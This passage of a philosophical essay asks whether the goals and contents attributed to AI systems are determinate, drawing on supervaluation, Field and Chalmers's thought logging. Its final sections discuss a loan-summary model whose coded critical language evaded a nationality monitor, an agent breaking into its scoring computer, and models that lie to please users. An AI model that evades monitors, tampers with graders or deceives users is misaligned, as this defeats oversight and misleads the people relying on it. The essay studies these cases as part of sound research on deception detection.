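A weaker kind of equivalence holds if every situation the system can bring about satisfies either all the candidate goals or none of them. Suppose every rabbit within the robot's range wears a collar and there are no loose collars. The robot can't reach a rabbit without reaching a collar, or a collar without reaching a rabbit. Reaching a rabbit without a collar in the next county would still satisfy only one of the two goals, but the robot will never get there.

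The weakest kind of equivalence requires only that the candidates rank the system's options in the same order. For example, a rabbit may be in a burrow too narrow for the robot, so that the robot can stop only one, two or three metres away. On one reading, the robot wants to get within two metres of the rabbit, and the closer the better. On another, it wants to touch the rabbit, and a near miss is better than a distant one. Stopping one metre away is the best option on both readings, but it achieves the robot's goal only on the first. Reward functions that differ by potential shaping are also equivalent in this weak sense.

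If goals are all-or-nothing and the interpretations assign the same probability to each outcome, each kind of equivalence implies the weaker ones. Goals with the same truth-conditions are satisfied in the same situations within the robot's reach. Each option therefore has the same chance of success under either goal, and the options rank in the same order.

The next table takes claims that are true on at least one candidate and shows whether they stay true on all of them.

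| Claim | Same truth-conditions | Agreement wherever the robot can go | Same ranking of options only |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has some goal. | survives | survives | survives |
| It would sooner approach the rabbit than stay put. | survives | survives | survives |
| Reaching a rabbit within its range would satisfy it. | survives | survives | can fail |
| It wants a rabbit and not a collar. | survives | can fail | can fail |
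| One of its patterns refers to this particular rabbit. | can fail | can fail | can fail |

For the last row, suppose the rabbit is called Clover. "Only Clover's presence would satisfy the robot" describes when the whole want is satisfied, so it still holds if the candidates have the same truth-conditions. But "One of the robot's patterns refers to Clover" is about a part of the want, so it fails if twisted interpretations are admissible.

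"The robot has some goal" is true under every candidate on the list only because every candidate is a goal. The list therefore presupposes that the robot has a goal and can't be evidence for one.

Agreement about the situations within reach depends on how much the system can do. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine replacing the mouse with a stone. The stone can't move, so it does as well as it possibly could at reaching cheese, or at any other goal we might give it. In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in no matter which way it turns. They concede that the measure of goal-directedness they are criticising may already exclude the stone. The black hole is a harder case, because whether the measure excludes it depends on what counts as affecting the outcome.

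All goals are equivalent in the second sense for a stone because it can't do anything, not because it has a definite goal. This kind of equivalence can also disappear without any change in the network. If the engineers fit a larger battery and the robot can reach rabbits without collars, the difference between wanting rabbits and wanting collars starts to matter, and the engineers would have to recheck any claim that relied on the two always going together.

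### What several contents can do together

Bergman denies that content has to be determinate to be useful. He thinks we should judge a theory that gives a state several contents as we would one that gives it a single content, by asking whether the contents do what we expect of content. He lists three things. Content sets a norm, so that a state can be mistaken. It rationalises behaviour, in the sense that the behaviour is fitting if the content is true. And a state carries information about what it represents, by making what it represents more probable.

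The frog's state X could represent a speck or an insect. Each candidate sets its own norm, and a passing pellet meets the speck norm but violates the insect norm. Both candidates make sense of the frog's behaviour. Snapping is fitting if an insect is passing, and also if a speck is, because specks in a frog's normal surroundings are usually insects. X makes it more probable that there is a speck and more probable that there is an insect. Bergman concludes that the two candidates together give a better description of what X does than either gives alone.

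This works because the candidates are compatible. Suppose they were "an insect is flitting by" and "no insect is flitting by". X couldn't make both more probable, since whatever raises the probability of one lowers that of the other, and snapping couldn't be the fitting response to both. The norms would also be useless, because X would always meet one and violate the other, so nothing could count as a clear success or a clear mistake.

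Bergman thinks that function leaves only complementary candidates, because each candidate describes one aspect of the same past successes, and conditions that held together can't contradict each other. For example, rabbits, collars and brown shapes were all present in the robot's successful trials.

We can adapt the three tests to goals by replacing "carries information about the surroundings" with "predicts what the system will do". Rabbits and collars pass, as do candidates A, B and C in the table of eight situations. Finding rabbits and avoiding rabbits fail as a pair, because every encounter with a rabbit would be a success on one reading and a failure on the other, and driving up to a rabbit makes sense only if the goal is to find rabbits.

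Passing Bergman's tests doesn't mean passing the strict test, since the pellet still counts as a speck but not as an insect. Bergman holds that X is then right in one respect and wrong in another. One objection is that a correct representation is simply a true one, and truth is all-or-nothing. He replies that some philosophers think only language-like representations can be true, although other kinds can presumably still be correct or incorrect. He also suggests that truth belongs to propositions, not to the states that express them. But people do call sentences true, and he admits that he still has to explain how they can do this if a sentence can express several propositions.

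Bergman also grades the candidates. X is better evidence of a speck than of an insect, but the frog's snapping makes more sense if there is an insect. He cites a formal analysis by Manolo Martínez that supports both judgements and could quantify them. This would explain why theorists who study how the frog survives choose the insect, while those who study how it processes information choose the speck. Following Frances Egan, who regards attributions of content as tools for researchers, Bergman suggests that each choice is a convenient shorthand for the whole set of candidates.

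The proposal suits the robot well. An ecologist who uses the robot to count rabbits can say that it is looking for rabbits, and a technician repairing its camera can say that it is looking for brown shapes. Neither is wrong unless they claim that the other is wrong. But the shorthand doesn't help them if they disagree about whether the robot succeeded when it stopped beside a brown cushion.

### Reports of what someone said or wants

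The strict test might be too strict. Stephen Schiffer argued that supervaluationism implies that ordinary reports of what people say and think are false. *Vagueness and Indirect Discourse* (García-Carpintero, 2000) sets out Schiffer's argument and replies to it.

Suppose that Al waves toward one end of a park and says that Ben was there. We report, "Al said that Ben was there." Many slightly different regions could be the referent of "there", and each admissible interpretation picks one of them. On each interpretation, our report is true only if Al said that Ben was in a region with perfectly sharp boundaries. Al said nothing that precise, so the report comes out false on every interpretation, although it is obviously true. A similar argument would make "the robot wants to find a rabbit" false. Each interpretation would set a sharp boundary on what counts as a rabbit, perhaps at an exact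 stage of an embryo's development, and the robot surely doesn't want anything so precise.

Schiffer considers the reply, which he credits to Field, that "there" in the report refers to the whole set of regions. He objects that a set of places isn't a place. If Al said that Ben was there, then there is somewhere Al said Ben was, and that has to be a place.

García-Carpintero answers that "there" can do two things in the report. It refers indeterminately to a region, which explains why there is somewhere Al said Ben was. It also indicates that Al picked out the region with a word that left a whole set of regions open. Only the second function distinguishes Al from someone who names a precise region by its coordinates. The report is true because Al was vague in roughly the way our own word is.

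The reply relies on the distinction between what a thought is about and how the thought presents that thing, for example as Superman or as Clark Kent. García-Carpintero has an independent reason to draw it, because he thinks vagueness belongs to our representations and not to the regions themselves. Schiffer prefers to explain vague thoughts by a basic difference in the role they play in thinking, an explanation García-Carpintero considers a last resort.

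If the reply works for Al, something similar may work for the robot. Suppose the candidates for both G and the English word "rabbit" are rabbits, undetached rabbit parts and rabbit stages. If we choose a candidate for each independently, "G represents rabbits" is unsettled, just as "/ is i" was unsettled although both symbols had the same two candidates. But "the robot wants to find a rabbit" could still be a good report, because the English word and the robot's state have the same candidates. It would be a bad report if G could also stand for collars, since "rabbit" can't.

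García-Carpintero was writing about human speakers, and Searle would object to extending García-Carpintero's reply to unconscious states, because Searle denied that unconscious facts can determine how a thought presents its object. But the extension requires only that an unconscious state could have a set of candidates, just as García-Carpintero represents the vagueness of Al's word by a set of regions. On this view, a report of the robot's goal is true if the set of candidates for its state roughly matches the set for our words. This standard is more reasonable for everyday reports than requiring the two to agree on every combination of choices, and it still excludes attributions that are too specific.

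### Counting candidates and being confident

Another way to relax the strict test is to count the candidates on which a sentence is true. A hare would satisfy two of the three candidates A, B and C, so perhaps "a hare would satisfy the robot" is two-thirds true. Fine's objection to degrees of truth doesn't apply, because the weights belong to whole interpretations. "A hare would satisfy the robot or it wouldn't" is true on all of them, so it gets the full weight.

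Choosing the weights is difficult. We could split candidate A into a hundred candidates that differ by a millimetre in how close the robot has to get to the animal. A hare would then satisfy nearly all the candidates, but we would have learned nothing about the robot. Weighting candidates by how well they fit the facts would avoid this if near-duplicates had to share a weight. But Bergman's grades produce two rankings, one for information and one for behaviour, and he doesn't combine them into a single score.

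Even if everyone agreed on a weight of two-thirds, the engineers wouldn't necessarily be right to be two-thirds confident that a hare would satisfy the robot. If they know that A, B and C are all admissible, they know that the question has no determinate answer. Field's account in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* implies that their confidence should then be zero.

On this account, a person's confidence in a claim A is the probability that A is determinately true. If D stands for "determinately", P for an ordinary probability and Q for the person's confidence, then

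Q(A) = P(DA).

Suppose an engineer hasn't yet worked out which candidates are admissible. She gives a probability of 0.3 that "a hare would satisfy the robot" is determinately true, 0.2 that it is determinately false, and 0.5 that it is neither. Her confidence that a hare would satisfy the robot is then 0.3, and her confidence that it wouldn't is 0.2. These add up to 0.5 instead of 1 because she is 0.5 confident that the question has no determinate answer. She is still fully confident that a hare either would or wouldn't satisfy the robot, because this is determinately true whichever candidates are admissible.

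If she later becomes certain that there is no fact, her confidence in each answer falls to 0, while her confidence in the either-or claim stays at 1. When someone merely doesn't know the answer to a question that an experiment can answer, their confidences in the two answers should add up to 1. For example, before the researchers moved the coin in CoinRun, an observer might have been 0.5 confident that the agent would go for it and 0.5 confident that it wouldn't.

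The engineer is exactly as confident that a hare would *determinately* satisfy the robot as she is that a hare would satisfy it. This looks odd, because the first claim is stronger. Field answers that the claims differ in how confident she is that they are not true. If the limits of determinacy are clear, her confidence is 0.7 that a hare would *not* determinately satisfy the robot, but only 0.2 that a hare would not satisfy it.

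Field doubts that admissible interpretations can explain what "determinately" means. An interpretation seems to be admissible if it isn't determinately wrong, and that definition uses the word we wanted to explain. So he explains the word by its effect on a person's confidence, and compares this to the way philosophers explain objective chance. The engineers can avoid part of the circularity, because they can say what causes G and what training rewarded without using "determinately". They still need the word to say that the questions these facts leave open have no answer.

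Field's account affects what people do. His example is the question of how many real numbers there are, which the standard axioms of set theory don't settle. A mathematician who thinks the question has an answer will look for evidence, while one who thinks it has none will regard several answers as worth developing and choose between them for convenience. The engineers can likewise stop running experiments to find out whether the robot really wants hares. Whether it will chase a hare is a question about behaviour that does have an answer, so people can be confident about it in the ordinary way.

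### Keeping a log of a system's thoughts

Some researchers want to make many such attributions automatically. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes building "thought logging" tools that record an AI system's most relevant beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time. He argues that these tools need to identify whole propositions and not just active concepts, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans". They also need to identify the system's attitude to each proposition, since believing that a war has broken out is very different from having war as a goal.

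Chalmers tries to avoid the debate about whether AI systems have minds by extending the notion of an attitude. He finds it plausible that a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70, even if it doesn't believe or want anything in the ordinary sense. An unconscious network could have attitudes in this extended sense, but extending the notion doesn't make their contents determinate.

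*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a 2026 philosophy conference, objects that several incompatible interpretations of an agent may fit equally well. If the best interpretation fixes the agent's attitudes, there may then be no unique series of beliefs and goals to record, and what goes into the log will depend on the interpreter's choices. The abstract concludes that we must either give up the idea that interpretation fixes attitudes or find constraints strict enough to leave only one set of attitudes.

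The objection is sound against a log meant to be a unique and complete record, but a log can also be partial. Suppose the robot is driving round the hedge. On one interpretation, it wants a rabbit and believes one is behind the hedge. On another, it wants a collar and believes one is there. The entry "It expects to find what it wants behind the hedge" is true on both interpretations, and would remain true on all of them if we added a third on which it wants water and expects to find it there. The entry doesn't depend on which interpretation the interpreter chooses, and it is useful to someone who wants to know why the robot turned.

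A fuller log could record each admissible interpretation as a whole. If it listed the possible wants and the possible beliefs in separate columns, a reader could combine the want for a rabbit with the belief about a collar, a pair that no admissible interpretation contains. Field used correlated choices to solve the same problem for words.

A log can warrant an alarm even when the goal attribution fails the strict test. If "Kill humans" and "Protect humans" are both admissible readings of a system's goal, it isn't determinately true that the system's goal is to kill humans, but its operators would still be foolish to ignore the first reading. They should find out whether the two readings predict different behaviour in any situation the system could reach, including those that new abilities would make possible.

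Rajcic and Søgaard are more pessimistic and conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. In their view, a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Part of their argument is that we can always make a goal more specific. For example, a mouse might want this piece of cheese or any piece, and it might want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later.

These questions cast doubt on very specific attributions. But if every admissible answer implies that the mouse has to get some cheese, that requirement doesn't depend on the observer. Rajcic and Søgaard make a stronger point when they ask what counts as wanting, for example whether a mouse that wants cheese only tomorrow wants cheese. "Want" is then unclear as well as "cheese", and an admissible interpretation has to make both precise.

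### Desires and deception in language models

With language models, we must also ask whether there is a goal to interpret at all. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that these models have internal states that represent the world, but they leave open whether the models have desires. Some evidence favors attributing desires to them. Goldstein and Levinstein cite experiments with a bargaining game in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. ChatGPT-4 tended to ask for less as the responder if it had already played the proposer. Agents that write software also divide a task into steps, run tests and revise their plans when something fails.

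Goldstein and Levinstein see instability as the most serious threat, since a small change in the wording of a request can produce very different behaviour. They suggest two replies. Each conversation may involve a separate agent with its own desires, so that the one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry. Or a single goal, such as pleasing the user, may underlie all the conversations, with some of the inconsistent answers being lies.

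The claim that a model in the middle of a chess game is trying to win holds whether it wants to win for its own sake or to please the user. These two readings lead to different predictions if the user says that he is discouraged and would love to win for once. Continuing to play hard would be evidence for the first reading, and letting him win would be evidence for the second. One game wouldn't be enough to decide between them, since rewording the user's remark might reverse the result. If the results kept changing with irrelevant details of wording, and nothing in the network favoured either reading, it would be reasonable to conclude that the question of why the model is trying to win has no answer.

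Goldstein and Levinstein also consider the possibility that an agent's apparent goals are only a patchwork of tendencies from its training and instructions. If so, "it has some goal" is false, and there are no candidate goals to which the strict test could apply.

Claims about deception are even harder to establish, because they combine claims about beliefs and goals. A mouse that moves away from cheese might be trying to mislead a rival, but it might also have a poor sense of smell. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to give someone a false belief to achieve something. To test a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack such examples, because the labels depend on a model's beliefs and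 goals, which may be underdetermined for current language models.

Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries in more critical language, which the monitor didn't catch. It may have been planning to conceal something from the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of describing some people more harshly, much as an opossum plays dead without planning to fool a predator. They expect the second, simpler explanation to be right because the training was so narrow, but they think it needs investigating.

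On both explanations, the summaries conveyed a bias that the monitor missed, and a bank would want to know that whatever the model intended. To tell the explanations apart, researchers could give the model reason to believe that nobody was checking for nationality. If it kept using coded criticism, that would suggest a habit, whereas a switch to mentioning nationality openly would suggest a plan.

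Such experiments can go wrong if a prompt changes the model's beliefs in a way the researchers didn't intend. Smith and colleagues describe cases in which a model seems to be lying because it contradicts what it said in another context. But the prompt may have changed what the model believes, and if so, it is being honest. They also discuss models told to play a deceptive character. It is unclear whether such a model intends to deceive anyone or is just following instructions.

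If a case is still unsettled after all the relevant experiments, neither "deceptive" nor "honest" is the right label for it. Researchers could give such cases a third label and exclude them when scoring a detector. They would have to report how many they excluded, since a detector that works only on clear cases might be of little use in practice.

Investigators may also have to choose between rival goals after something has gone wrong. Suppose that an agent breaks into the computer that scores its test. It may have wanted to steal the answers or to find out how the scoring works. Either goal would explain the break-in, so the break-in is no evidence for one over the other. The investigators should look for a later point at which the two goals would have led to different actions, such as a moment when the agent could have opened either a file of answers or the scoring program. If there was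 no such point, they can try to create one by running the agent again in a copy of the same surroundings. Until they have evidence of this kind, they can say only that the agent wanted something from the scoring computer.
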